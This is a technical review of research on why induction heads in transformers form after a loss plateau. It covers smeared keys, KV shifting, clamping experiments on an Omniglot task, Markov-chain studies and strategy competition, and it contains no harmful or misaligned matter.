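With 25 vectors, attention improves gradually. With 512, it takes 416 units of time to reach 1%, but only 18 units to go from 10% to 50%. If the output matrix has to be learned too, the formula that Zucchet and colleagues fitted to their simulations gives a plateau of about 5,600 units for 512 vectors with 64 dimensions. Supplying the output matrix shortens the wait about tenfold, but the onset is still sudden. The earlier product model did not show this sudden onset because its single remaining factor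 learned at full speed from the start.

This simplified layer has only one score per position, regardless of the vectors it reads, so its exact times don't apply to a transformer. Similar plateaus also appear in fuller one-layer models, and *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that the plateau is longer with softmax attention than with linear attention.

Language models provide some evidence as well. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the point at which Pythia models learned to continue a repeated string. In one example, two heads went from nearly uniform attention in one training snapshot to a previous-token pattern and a copying pattern in the next. Putting the later snapshot's attention patterns into the earlier model recovered most of the missing performance, so much of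 what the model needed besides attention was evidently already in place.

But most of those snapshots are 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, apart. The researchers also selected heads by how much their new attention patterns improved the answer, which favors heads that had changed a lot. The example shows that previous-token attention can change over the same interval as the ability, but it doesn't show whether either head changed abruptly within that interval.

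### What a sudden onset can establish

The previous-token result applies only partly to language models. Lavie and colleagues train their network to output the previous token at every position, whereas a language model is trained to predict the next token, so a previous-token head is useful only if it helps with that prediction. Lavie and colleagues name a two-layer network as the next case to study, because the later layer might change the type of transition.

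If one part can appear suddenly on its own, a sudden onset doesn't prove that several parts had to come together. The first-order transition also resembles reorganization more than the addition of a missing part, because one attention pattern in the head replaces another that competes with it. The resemblance is limited, since the earlier pattern, near-uniform attention, is mostly what softmax produces before the head has learned anything.

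Linear attention is a better example of reorganization. There the head first learns to attend equally to every position, which lowers the loss, and later learns to attend to the previous token instead. That change is gradual even though it replaces an earlier solution, and a head with little to unlearn can change suddenly. We therefore can't tell from the shape of the loss curve whether a change is completion or reorganization.

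## Training experiments that supply one part of the circuit

A more direct way to study the delay is to build part of the circuit into a network and see what the network is still slow to learn. If missing parts cause the delay, supplying one should make induction heads form earlier. Olsson and colleagues tried this in small language models by changing how attention computes its keys. Singh and colleagues used a small network trained to label images, in which they could supply each part of the circuit separately or in combination.

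### Smeared keys

In an ordinary transformer, a key contains information about the previous token only if an earlier head has recorded it. Olsson and colleagues removed this requirement by mixing each key with the key of the token before it:

smeared key(j) = s × key(j) + (1 − s) × key(j − 1)

Each head has its own mixing share s, which training adjusts. To keep s between 0 and 1, the model stores an unrestricted number α and computes s = 1/(1 + e^(−α)). The first token has no predecessor, so it keeps its own key.

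In the earlier example, a start marker followed by "Mrs Dursley met Mrs", suppose the query at the final "Mrs" scores 5 against the ordinary key for "Mrs" and 0 against every other key, including the start marker's. When s = 1, the head works like an ordinary one and attends to copies of "Mrs", while "Dursley" gets 0.3% of the attention. "Dursley" gets 32% at s = 0.5 and 97% at s = 0. Changing one number can therefore turn a head that already matches identical tokens into an induction head, provided it also copies what it attends to.

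Smeared keys supply more of the circuit than a previous-token head does. The induction head's key map no longer has to pick out information about the previous token from the residual stream, so the head only has to learn to match tokens with themselves.

Olsson and colleagues reasoned that if induction heads drive most in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might do so earlier. If induction heads were only one of several major causes, some of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer models did gain in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and the two-layer models gained it earlier than usual. Olsson and colleagues write that larger models also gain it earlier, but they show smeared-key results only for one- and two-layer models.

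The smeared-key models had the same proportions and training as the ordinary small models, including the same rising learning rate and order of training text. Neither of these alone can have set the time of the phase change, because it began at a different time in the smeared-key models.

The result is also better explained by the circuit's parts depending on each other during learning than by their being learned separately. In the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues tracked, previous-token heads formed before induction heads. If the parts developed separately and the match step came last, supplying the previous-token head should have made little difference. But smeared keys also make the match step easier, so they may have sped up that step directly.

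Smeared keys could also make the onset earlier by leaving a head much less to reorganize. An ordinary head that attends to earlier copies of the current token needs a new key map before it can do induction. With smeared keys, it can keep its old map and change s instead.

### What removing heads adds

Olsson and colleagues also ran more than 50,000 ablations, removing one head at a time from the small models at snapshots throughout training. They mainly reported pattern-preserving ablations. In the attention-only models, induction heads seemed to account for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

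They also checked whether removing a head undid the phase change. For each of 10,000 tokens, they compared how much the loss changed over the phase change with how much it changed when they removed a single head. Removing an induction head moved the losses back toward their values before the phase change. This is stronger evidence than a smaller in-context learning score, because it depends on which predictions got worse.

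The evidence is weaker for larger models. For small models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues considered the ablations only suggestive of how much in-context learning induction heads provide, and they ran no ablations on their six full-scale models. Larger models have more heads to remove, and each test takes more computation. The team estimated that a full set of ablations takes about 21 times as much computation for a model with ten times as many parameters.

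*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports ablations that removed eight or nine previous-token heads at once in three models, each with about a billion active parameters. It measured how often the model's top prediction correctly continued a synthetic repeated pattern.

| Model | Intact | Without previous-token heads | Without matched random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
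| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Pythia gives the clearest result because removing random heads did no harm, whereas in OLMoE it eliminated most of the ability. All three models did poorly on this test before any ablation, so the experiment covers only a small part of what their induction circuits can do.

However, ablating a head in a finished model can't explain the delay. Barez and colleagues point out that the ablation shows only that the behavior depends on the head at that checkpoint. A previous-token head could be essential at the end of training even if it was ready long before the phase change and never delayed it.

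### Mixing neighboring tokens in larger models

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) extended the smeared-key idea to values in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*. Each head has four learned numbers. Two mix the current and previous keys, and two mix the current and previous values. An induction head can then take its key from one token and its value from the next.

The first experiment used models with about 20 million parameters, trained on random sequences in which the same token always had the same successor within a sequence. A standard one-layer model struggled to learn the task. A standard two-layer model and a one-layer model with KV shifting both learned it perfectly, but the model with KV shifting learned much faster. Increasing the standard model to four layers didn't make it learn any sooner, so extra depth didn't give the same speedup as building in access to the previous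 token.

KV shifting made no clear difference on another task, in which the models had to memorize which token followed each of about 200 pairs of tokens. This makes it less likely that the gain on induction came from a general improvement in training.

In language models, KV shifting raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 36.5 to 38.6 for a model with 2.9 billion parameters, and from 38.1 to 38.8 for one with 19 billion. Xu and colleagues also examined the smaller model's mixing numbers after 500 billion training tokens. Of its 128 sets of keys and values, 102 drew both mainly from the same token, 17 drew the key mainly from the previous token and the value from the current one, as an induction head requires, and 9 did the reverse. The model therefore made some use of the shortcut, but these counts alone aren't enough to identify induction heads.

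Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested a broader form of local mixing called Canon layers. At several points in each transformer layer, they add to every vector a learned weighted sum of that vector and the three before it. A model with 8 billion parameters and Canon layers needed about 28% fewer training tokens to match the ordinary model's final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving. The models with Canon layers also used a reduced form of position encoding, so the comparison measures the combined effect of both changes.

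Canon layers also helped models retrieve information from a text. In one test, the model read five people's birth years scattered through about 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, then had to give one of them. Adding Canon layers raised the accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters from 39.8% to 93.1%. An induction circuit that matches only the last token couldn't solve this, because the same words come before every year. Two open models, Inkling with 975 billion parameters and Marin with 535 billion, also mix neighboring keys.

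Earlier formation of induction heads probably explains only a small part of these gains. Pythia 1B had induction heads by about 2 billion tokens, so forming them earlier could directly save at most that many, whereas Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter model saved about 280 billion. Local mixing must therefore help in other ways too. Neither Allen-Zhu nor Xu and colleagues measured when induction heads formed in their large models. Their results show that giving each position built-in access to the previous token is useful at scale, but the evidence that it makes the phase change happen earlier still comes from small models.

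### A task small enough to clamp

Singh and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on images from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each training sequence contained two labeled images followed by a repeat of one of them, and the network had to give the repeated image's label. For the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", where letters stand for images and digits for labels, the answer is 0.

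The main experiments used 50 characters, with one image of each, and five labels. A separate, fixed image-recognition network turned the images into vectors. The labels changed randomly between sequences, so the transformer couldn't memorize which label belonged to which image. The transformer had eight heads in each layer and 64-dimensional vectors. A standard training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, which made it practical to repeat training under many conditions.

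The network first learned to split its prediction equally between the two labels in the sequence, which gives a loss of log 2 (about 0.69) and an accuracy of 50%. Guessing among all five labels would give a loss of log 5 and an accuracy of 20%. After a plateau at log 2, the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy reached 99.99%. The network had learned a general rule, since it also did well on 100 characters it had never seen and on pairs of labels that had never appeared together in training.

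Singh and colleagues then trained new networks with parts of the circuit clamped from the start. They named the approach after optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control chosen nerve cells. For these experiments they kept only the second-layer head that was strongest in the full network, and it still went through a phase change when trained alone.

The researchers clamped activations instead of copying weights from a trained network because copying gave misleading results. A new network learned much faster with the trained first layer of a network that had started from the same random weights than with one from a network that had started from different weights. Both first layers worked, but they wrote their information in different directions of the residual stream, and the second layer had to learn which directions to read.

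### The clamps, one by one

The table shows what the network still had to learn under each clamp. The paper gives durations in iterations, but these are probably training sequences, since a standard run covered only about a million sequences in batches of 32.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole circuit | Plateau, then a phase change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
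| Attention to the previous token | Copying that token forward, match step, output-copy step | Similar phase change |
| Whole previous-token head | Match step, output-copy step | Sharper phase change, about 75,000 iterations |
| Previous-token head and match step | Output-copy step | Smooth exponential fall |
| Output-copy step | Previous-token head, match step | Short plateau, then a phase change of about 50,000 iterations |
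| Previous-token head and output-copy step | Match step | Nearly smooth fall |

For the first clamp, Singh and colleagues made one first-layer head put all its attention on the previous token. This barely affected the phase change, so learning to attend to the previous token can't have been the main cause of the delay. The head still had to learn to copy the token forward, and the second layer still had to learn to use it. Clamping several heads this way gave similar results, but clamping all eight slowed learning severely. The researchers suspected that some first-layer heads normally help with output copying and couldn't do so when every head was fixed on the previous token.

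The second clamp supplied the whole previous-token head and required two passes through the network. For "A 0 B 1 A", the first pass gave the second layer "A A 0 B A", so that each label's position held the image before it. The second layer computed its attention from this input, and in the second pass it applied the same attention to values from the original sequence. The phase change became much sharper but didn't disappear, so the second layer alone still contained parts that depended on each other.

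The researchers fixed the induction head's attention entirely on the correct label, which supplied both the previous-token head and the match step. The model then had to learn only output copying, and the loss fell exponentially from the start. Output copying therefore seems to be a single part, with no slow interaction inside it.

The output-copy clamp used the induction head's attention scores for the two labels in the sequence directly as their logits and effectively ruled out the other labels. The network then had to learn only where to attend, but training still showed a short plateau and a phase change. When Singh and colleagues also supplied the previous-token head, leaving only the match step to learn, the loss fell almost smoothly.

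### Why the result points to three parts

Supplying the previous-token head did not remove the phase change, and neither did supplying the output-copy step. The phase change largely disappeared only when a single part remained to be learned. If the circuit had only two interacting parts, supplying either one should have left a smooth curve. The results match the three-vector model, and they led Singh and colleagues to add output copying to the two parts that researchers had usually emphasized.

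Supplying either the previous-token head or the output-copy step made the loss drop happen earlier in training. This suggests that learning each part depends on the other, because if the model learned them separately, only supplying the part it learns last should have made the drop earlier.

However, none of the clamps leaves only the previous-token head to learn. Singh and colleagues showed that the output-copy step develops smoothly when it is the only part left to learn, and that the match step nearly does, but they inferred the previous-token head's role from what happened when they supplied it. Testing the missing case matters because a previous-token head can in theory appear suddenly on its own.

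The sharper phase change also doesn't quite match the simple product model. In that model, supplying one of three parts greatly shortens the wait, but the rise from 10% to 90% takes about as long as before. When Singh and colleagues supplied the previous-token head, the phase change shrank to well under half its length. Clamping that head may have done more than complete one factor in a product.

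Output copying improves smoothly when the match step is clamped to be correct from the start of training, but this smooth improvement was not visible in checkpoints from normal training. In a separate analysis, Singh and colleagues took those checkpoints, replaced the induction head's attention with perfect attention and measured the loss, which is meant to track the quality of output copying at each point in training. The loss still dropped suddenly. The three-vector model showed the same discrepancy.

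### More classes and more labels

Singh and colleagues also changed the task to make individual parts of the circuit harder to learn. Using more characters, which they call classes, or more possible labels delayed the phase change. They then repeated the clamping experiments to find which part each change had slowed.

More classes slowed the match step, because it had to distinguish a character from more alternatives, but didn't slow the output-copy step. More labels slowed output copying and left the match step about as fast as before. When the researchers supplied only the previous-token head, each change caused a delay, so an experimenter who treated the induction head as a single part couldn't have told the two causes apart.

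These delays are further evidence that the parts depend on each other. If the network learned the parts separately, slowing one should delay the circuit only if that part became the last to finish. Slowing either of two parts delayed the whole circuit. But a large enough slowdown could have made each of them the last to finish in turn, so the experiment alone doesn't settle the question. Repeats from other random starting weights mostly gave the same pattern, except that a network with 15 labels sometimes learned as quickly as one with 10.

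Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models by making output copying harder. Their experiments used far fewer labels than a language model has tokens, and language models can also learn output copying for other purposes before the circuit forms. The effect might therefore be much weaker in language models.

### Redundant heads speed up learning

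The full network developed several induction heads whose contributions added together. To test whether all of them were necessary, Singh and colleagues trained the network eight times from the same starting weights, each time with a different second-layer head active and the other seven switched off. The network learned the task with any one of the heads, but the phase change came later than in the full network. With the strongest head and any one of the others active, the loss curve was close to that of the full network.

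The network thus does not need the extra heads for the finished ability, but they help it get there sooner. One likely reason is that random starting weights give some heads a better start, and a network with more heads is more likely to contain one of these. The head that learned fastest when trained alone was also the first to appear in the full network. After that, the order no longer matched the heads' individual speeds, and the second to appear was the third slowest when trained alone.

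Later heads may develop by correcting the mistakes of earlier ones. The strongest head made relatively more errors when copying two of the five labels, and two heads that formed later were especially good at copying those labels. But the other heads generally did worse on the sequences the strongest head got wrong, which suggests those sequences were simply harder. Singh and colleagues consider the evidence mixed.

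The number of induction heads is also a poor guide to how well a larger model copies. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), the new models copied better than standard ones on repeated random sequences, yet with 128 tokens of text they had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the standard models.

Heads can also compete to form the circuit. In a model with three attention layers, an induction circuit can use any two. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) varied the starting strengths of components in such a model and recorded which circuit won. Strengthening a component sometimes helped a circuit that didn't contain it. According to the paper, this happened because the component promoted a second circuit, which suppressed a third and allowed the first to win. Supplying a part to a large network may therefore help a different circuit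 from the one the experimenter intended.

### How far the clamping results carry over

A clamped part works perfectly from the first step, while a part learned in ordinary training starts out weak and improves alongside the others. Clamping can therefore show that a missing part causes delay, but the size of the effect may be different for a part that is only half formed.

Singh and colleagues partly addressed this by fixing a head's attention at intermediate levels of accuracy, such as 70% on the correct label and 30% on the wrong one. When attention was fairly accurate, the rest of the network still learned smoothly. Learning slowed as accuracy fell, and the usual phase change appeared once the head favored neither label. A partly correct match step is therefore enough to speed up output copying, as mutual dependence predicts. However, accuracy stayed fixed within each run, so the experiment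 didn't test what happens when the parts improve together.

Another problem is that the previous-token clamp separates the label from the record of the image before it. A real network has to keep these signals apart itself, because the residual stream normally mixes them at the label's position. The clamp delivered them in separate passes, which made it easier for the key and value maps to read the right one. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it makes the remaining phase change more telling, since it survived even in an easier task. That argument is sound, but it doesn't apply to the reduction from 200,000 to 75,000 iterations, some of which may have come from separating the signals.

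The parts of the circuit are also less separate in an ordinary network than in the clamped ones. Besides its three previous-token heads, the first layer had five heads that mostly prepared information for the induction heads to copy. When the researchers removed those five and kept the second layer's attention unchanged, accuracy fell to 34%, but it was still 99.85% when they removed the three previous-token heads in the same way. Output copying in this network therefore depended on both layers, although the clamping experiments assign it to the second.

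The clamps are less informative about reorganization, because each one starts with an untrained network and so doesn't test whether a network that has already settled on the plateau has to undo something. One result is a hint that the plateau isn't hard to leave. With output copying supplied, the network can only divide its prediction between the two labels in the sequence, so it starts near the plateau's loss of log 2. When the previous-token head was supplied too, the loss fell from there almost smoothly. But the clamp put the network at that loss, and weights learned during a real plateau might be harder to change.

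*Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes a related experiment in a small model that normally passes through three phases, each with its own circuit. Networks restricted from the start to the first or second phase's circuit never got past that phase's accuracy. Networks given only the third phase's circuit reached 100% accuracy in a single step, so the earlier circuits were unnecessary once the final one was available. Because this experiment supplied a whole circuit, it doesn't show whether the earlier circuits had helped build the final one or delayed it.

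When a network can solve the task another way, the speed at which the induction circuit forms can also determine whether it forms at all. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies models that either memorize their training tasks or develop an induction head that works on new ones. The models memorized when there were few training tasks and developed the induction head when there were more than about 94. Slowing the formation of only the circuit that contained the induction head moved this threshold. In the task used by Singh and colleagues, random labels make memorization useless, so slowing the circuit delayed its formation but did not prevent it.

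The Omniglot task is also simpler than language in that every sequence has five positions, the network is graded on only one prediction, and the repeated image is identical to the original. The main results held in five networks with different starting weights, so they are reliable for this task. But supplying a previous-token head or output copying might save less time in a language model, which may already have learned much of what the clamp provides.

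Researchers have influenced how induction heads develop in larger language models by changing how much a model gains from induction. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) suppresses copying in models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters by leaving some predictions out of the training loss. *Patterning* (2026) gives some training tokens more or less weight, which can speed up the formation of induction heads or almost entirely prevent it. Neither method supplies a previous-token head, match step or output-copy step while leaving the others to develop, so the evidence that the three parts depend on each other still comes mainly from Singh and colleagues' small network.

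## What the model does before the circuit forms

During the plateau, a network already predicts better than chance. In the Omniglot task, for example, it splits its prediction between the two labels in the sequence. The clamping experiments couldn't test whether solutions like this hinder the circuit's formation. Researchers have investigated this by tracking these solutions as the circuit forms and by changing the training data so that they no longer help.

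Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, a tendency known as simplicity bias, so an earlier solution is expected. The network may simply stop relying on that solution as it learns more. The change counts as reorganization only if the earlier solution's components take on a different job and the circuit's onset depends on that change.

### Counting tokens before counting pairs

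In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only transformers on random Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current token. Each sequence had its own probabilities, as in the task that Nichani and colleagues analyzed. Most experiments used two or three symbols and sequences of 100 tokens.

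Take a chain in which A follows A 90% of the time and B follows B 80% of the time. In the long run, two thirds of its tokens are A. A model could predict the next token in three ways:

| Strategy | Probability of A after A | Probability of A after B | Average loss in a long sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Token frequencies | 67% | 67% | 0.64 |
| Pair statistics | 90% | 20% | 0.38 |

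Using pair statistics requires an induction circuit that averages over the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token. The best estimate adds one to each count. If A has appeared nine times before and another A followed it eight of those times, the estimated probability of A is (8 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 82%.

The transformers went through these strategies in order. Their loss fell quickly to the level of the frequency strategy, hardly improved for a long time, then fell abruptly to nearly the best possible level. When Edelman and colleagues compared the model's predictions with those of each strategy, the predictions were closest to the frequency strategy during the plateau, then moved away from it and toward pair statistics at the second drop. Ten runs with different random seeds differed only in timing. One-layer models never got past the frequency strategy, even with eight times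 as much training. When each token depended on the two before it, a model with three heads per layer went through four stages: uniform guesses, then statistics of single tokens, pairs and triples.

The order of these stages doesn't show that the second strategy had to displace the first. The two strategies make different predictions, so any model that adopts the better one moves away from the other, whether or not the first hindered the second.

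A change to the training data provides stronger evidence. Edelman and colleagues trained models on two-symbol chains in which both symbols were about equally common in the long run, which makes frequencies almost useless for prediction. These models learned pair statistics much faster and without the long plateau, even when tested on the original mix of chains. The researchers concluded that the frequency solution may delay the circuit, though they stated this without the "may" in the abstract of a workshop version of *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*.

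The cautious wording was better because balancing the symbols also leaves the circuit more error to learn from, and that alone speeds up learning in the product model. With the original two-symbol chains, switching from frequencies to pair statistics lowers the loss by about 0.08 nats in long sequences. With perfectly balanced chains, switching from a uniform guess to pair statistics lowers it by 0.19 nats.

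The balanced chains also give the match step a cleaner signal. In a simplified model, the first training step on balanced chains strengthens almost only the matches between identical tokens. On the original chains, it also strengthens wrong matches, about a quarter as much as correct ones. The faster learning therefore shows that the plateau depends on how useful frequencies are, but it doesn't show that the model has to undo the frequency solution.

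### How half a circuit ends up counting tokens

The simplified model also shows where the frequency solution could come from. Its two trainable parts are a list of numbers that sets how much the first layer takes from the current token and each earlier one, and a matrix that sets how strongly the second layer matches each pair of tokens. Output copying is built in.

The model counts single tokens if its first layer uses only the current token and the matrix treats all token pairs alike. It counts pairs of adjacent tokens, as an induction circuit does, if the first layer uses only the previous token and the matrix matches only identical tokens.

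All the numbers start equal. Edelman and colleagues calculated the first two gradient steps for chains with two symbols. The matrix moves in the right direction immediately, because the entries for identical tokens grow about four times as fast as the others. The first layer gets no such guidance. In a sequence of t tokens, the signal for looking k tokens back is roughly proportional to

(t − k)(t − k + 1) / 2

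For a sequence of 100 tokens, this is 5,050 for the current token, 4,950 for the previous one and 4,851 for the one before that. The first layer therefore attends slightly more to the current token, when it should attend to the previous one. The previous token gets the largest signal only at the second step, once the matrix has begun to favor identical tokens.

The first layer can't learn its function until the second layer has partly learned its own. Until then, a nearly uniform matrix combined with a first layer that favors the current token comes close to the frequency solution. Edelman and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in the full transformer. If so, the frequency solution could be the circuit's output while its match step is still weak, and the parts' dependence on each other would be enough to explain the plateau.

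Some evidence suggests that the calculation applies to real transformers. It predicts that the first layer should temporarily favor all tokens an odd number of steps back (one, three, five and so on), although only the previous token is useful. Edelman and colleagues saw this pattern in their transformers shortly before the second drop in loss.

The simplified model spent little or no time on the frequency solution, even though it can represent that solution exactly. An easy solution is evidently not enough to produce a long plateau, and something else has to make the better solution slow to learn.

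### Slow attention under a flat loss

Transformers may be slow to learn attention itself. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* examines a task that needs no induction circuit. A one-layer, one-head transformer reads 16 numbers and must output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighboring pair, modulo 17. If the input begins 5, 14, 9, the output begins 5, 2, 6. The researchers used linear attention to rule out softmax as the cause of the plateau.

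The model soon learns to copy the first number. At the other positions it mostly repeats itself. About 50 steps into training, around 80% of its outputs match the next output. Its internal vectors at these positions also become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. This happens to the vectors that leave the attention layer, but not to those that enter it.

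Meanwhile, the share of attention that each output position gives to the numbers it needs rises gradually from near 0 to about 0.8. Much of this rise comes before the loss drops.

To test whether attention controls the plateau, the researchers multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant during training. With a factor of 10 from the start, the model learned sooner, and the cosine similarity peaked briefly at only about 0.6. Factors of 0.5 and 0.2 prolonged both the plateau and the repetition. When they began boosting attention at step 25, 50 or 75, the similarity fell at once.

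The finished model keeps the partial solution in this task, since it still copies the first number. The repetition disappears, but better attention seems to remove it directly, without a separate period of unlearning. The repetition is probably a symptom of poor attention. If the head delivers nearly the same information to every position, the rest of the network can hardly produce different outputs. Repetition also seems easy to learn, since the loss had no noticeable plateau when the task was to output the first number over and over.

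A further experiment fixed parts of the network at their values from a finished run and retrained the rest. Fixing the embeddings and the weights that determine the attention map removed the plateau. Also fixing the attention layer's value and output weights made learning slightly faster. But fixing the final output layer together with either the MLP or the embeddings still left a long plateau.

This fits a product model with unequal factors better than one in which all factors are alike. Attention starts far from its target and learns slowly, while the MLP learns quickly once it receives useful input, so supplying the MLP saves little time. If the factors were alike, supplying any one of them would shorten the wait equally.

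The comparison isn't entirely fair to the MLP, however. The attention test supplied the attention weights along with the embeddings they had learned to read. The MLP test supplied a trained MLP, but the network had to relearn how to write information in the directions that this MLP reads. Copying a trained layer into a new network caused the same kind of problem in the Omniglot experiments. A trained MLP may therefore help less than a clamp that supplied its function directly.

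The result also doesn't apply straightforwardly to induction circuits. In the clamping experiments, fixing one first-layer head's attention on the previous token barely changed the onset, while supplying output copying made it earlier. Attention may still be the slowest part of an induction circuit to form, but the match step is a more likely bottleneck than attention to the previous token.

Large language models go through a similar collapse. In one test, Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters generated eight tokens in response to each of 100 science questions. At the start of training, the average cosine similarity in the last layer was between 0.4 and 0.65. Within a few steps it rose above 0.9, and many answers consisted of one repeated token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 7B, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150, the first available snapshot, to 0.43 at step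 600.

In Pythia 1B, this collapse began hundreds of steps before induction heads appeared. Degenerate early solutions are therefore not limited to toy tasks, but the measurements don't link the end of the collapse to the start of induction.

### One head, three jobs

*Beyond Induction Heads* provides better evidence of displacement because it tracks what the heads do as well as what the model predicts. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by an MLP. It receives four items with their labels and has to label a fifth. Each training sequence uses one of three ways of assigning labels to the 64 types of item. The fifth item isn't among the first four, so the network can't copy its label and has to infer which assignment applies.

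In the first phase, both heads attend from the fifth item to itself. The network has memorized the item's possible labels but can't determine which assignment is in use, so its accuracy is 30% to 40%. In the second phase, the first-layer head attends to the labels in the sequence, and accuracy rises to about 75%. In the third phase, the first-layer head attends from each label to the item before it, like a previous-token head, the second-layer head attends to the labels, and accuracy reaches 100%.

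Looking at the labels alone helps by ruling out wrong answers. Suppose there are only two assignments, and "cat" has label 3 in one and label 7 in the other. If every label belongs to just one item and 7 appears next to "dog", then 7 can't be the label for "cat", so the answer must be 3. With K items and four examples, this happens with probability 4/(K − 1). Guessing the rest of the time gives an accuracy of

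½ + 2/(K − 1)

That is 79% for 8 items but only 56% for 32. Networks restricted to this circuit matched the formula almost exactly.

Here the heads do change function at the onset. The second-layer head's attention from the fifth item has to shift from that item itself to the labels, and softmax forces one share to fall as the other rises. The first-layer head makes a similar switch between the first and second phases. Its next change is less constrained because attention from the labels to the items before them doesn't use up any of the fifth item's attention, though both depend on the same query and key maps.

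The displacement seems to come partly from a shortage of heads. With two heads per layer, one head kept the memorized solution while the other developed the final circuit, and accuracy rose more smoothly. The second head still passed through the label-counting pattern around step 30,000, so its function changed even though the accuracy curve showed no clear jump. Language models have many heads in each layer, so a new circuit can more easily form without displacing an old one.

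The final circuit also doesn't have to grow out of the earlier ones. When the researchers made memorization harder by adding enough variation within each type of item, the network skipped both earlier phases and formed the final circuit directly. But the extra variation changes the final task as well, so this experiment can't show on its own whether the earlier circuits delay the final one.

### When the induction circuit is what gets displaced

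In the clearest case of displacement, another strategy replaced the induction circuit rather than the reverse. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) report this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They trained networks on Omniglot again, this time with 12,800 character classes, 20 images per class, and a permanent label for each class. One of the two labeled images in each sequence always belonged to the same class as the image the network had to label. The network could therefore use induction or memorize the labels.

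The model learned induction first and later switched to a mixed strategy, in which it remembered the label for the image's class but still needed to find that label in the sequence. Swapping the two labels in the sequence showed which strategy determined the model's output, because induction then gives the swapped label and the mixed strategy gives the original one. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present, and control of the output shifted from induction to the mixed strategy.

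The first layer was responsible for this change. Its heads at first attended from each label to the image before it, as previous-token heads do, and later from each label to itself. The second layer changed little. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier snapshots, the network behaved much as it had before the swap, except during the initial flat stretch. When they kept the first layer from one snapshot in all the later ones, the shift between strategies stopped.

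This is displacement in the full sense, but it happened after the onset, so it can't explain the plateau that came earlier. The memory strategy mostly helped the network get past that plateau. When the labels changed randomly between sequences, so that only induction worked, the network got stuck on a long plateau. It learned induction more easily when it could also memorize.

Singh and colleagues attribute this to the second layer, which both strategies share. When they gave the stuck network the second-layer and output weights from the end of the ordinary run, it learned quickly. Those weights had once been part of an induction circuit, so the researchers repeated the test with weights from a network trained on data that only the memory strategy could solve. Only weights from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that run allowed induction to form. The memory strategy apparently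 builds a part that induction can use, then specializes it too far.

Fully learning the memory strategy can also keep the induction circuit from forming. Networks that had already learned it didn't develop induction when training switched to data that allowed both strategies, whereas networks at an earlier stage did. This could be because the memory strategy is hard to unlearn, or because a network that already gives the right answers has little error left to train anything new.

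The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", and they reproduced it by extending the three-vector model. Vectors a, b and c represent induction, and d, b and c represent the memory strategy, so the two share b and c. The loss is

L = (induction error + μ) × (memory error) + α × |a|² |d|²

The last term penalizes having both a and d, as if they were competing for the first layer. When μ is positive, only the memory strategy can bring the loss to zero. The vector d is longer than a and takes more time to learn. In simulations, induction appears first, using b and c, and then a shrinks back to zero as d grows.

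Induction persists in this model when μ = 0. To imitate that case, the researchers made the matching image in the sequence identical to the one the network had to label, which makes induction more reliable. Induction then persisted in the transformer too.

As induction formed in the simulation, the memory strategy briefly got slightly worse. The transformer's loss on a test of that strategy showed a similar small setback at about the same time. Singh and colleagues don't fully understand the cause, and the setback may be a side effect of induction forming rather than something that had to happen first.

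### A sudden switch without restructuring

People's abrupt strategy changes don't necessarily require restructuring either. In *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to sort clouds of moving dots by pressing one of two keys. At first, only the direction of motion determined the right key, and the color of the dots was random. Then color began to predict the right key as well, but participants weren't told. On the hardest trials, only 5% of the dots moved in a common direction, so motion alone was a poor guide.

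Afterward, 57 people said they had used color. By a separate measure, 49 people improved more abruptly than anyone in a control group for whom color never became useful. They switched after an average of 130 trials.

The researchers gave the same task to 99 very small networks, with one input for motion and one for color. Each input passes through a weight and a gate:

output = sign(motion gate × motion weight × motion + color gate × color weight × color + noise)

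Training penalizes the absolute size of the gates and adds random noise to every update. Of the 99 networks, 46 switched abruptly, after an average of 175 trials.

While color is useless, the penalty keeps the color gate near zero. Noise can still change the color weight, because a closed gate stops the weight from affecting the output. Löwe and colleagues call this hidden preparation "silent knowledge". When color became useful, the average color weight was 1.2 in the networks that later switched and 0.4 in the others.

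The update rule shows why this matters. With the paper's settings, and ignoring noise, a nearly closed color gate opens only if

0.22 × color weight × remaining error > 0.07

A weight of 1.2 needs a remaining error of about 0.27, while a weight of 0.4 needs one of about 0.8. Once the gate begins to open, the gate and the weight strengthen each other. To test how much the starting weights matter, the researchers gave new networks the average weights of those that had switched. The share that switched rose from 46% to 71%, but no networks switched without noise in the updates.

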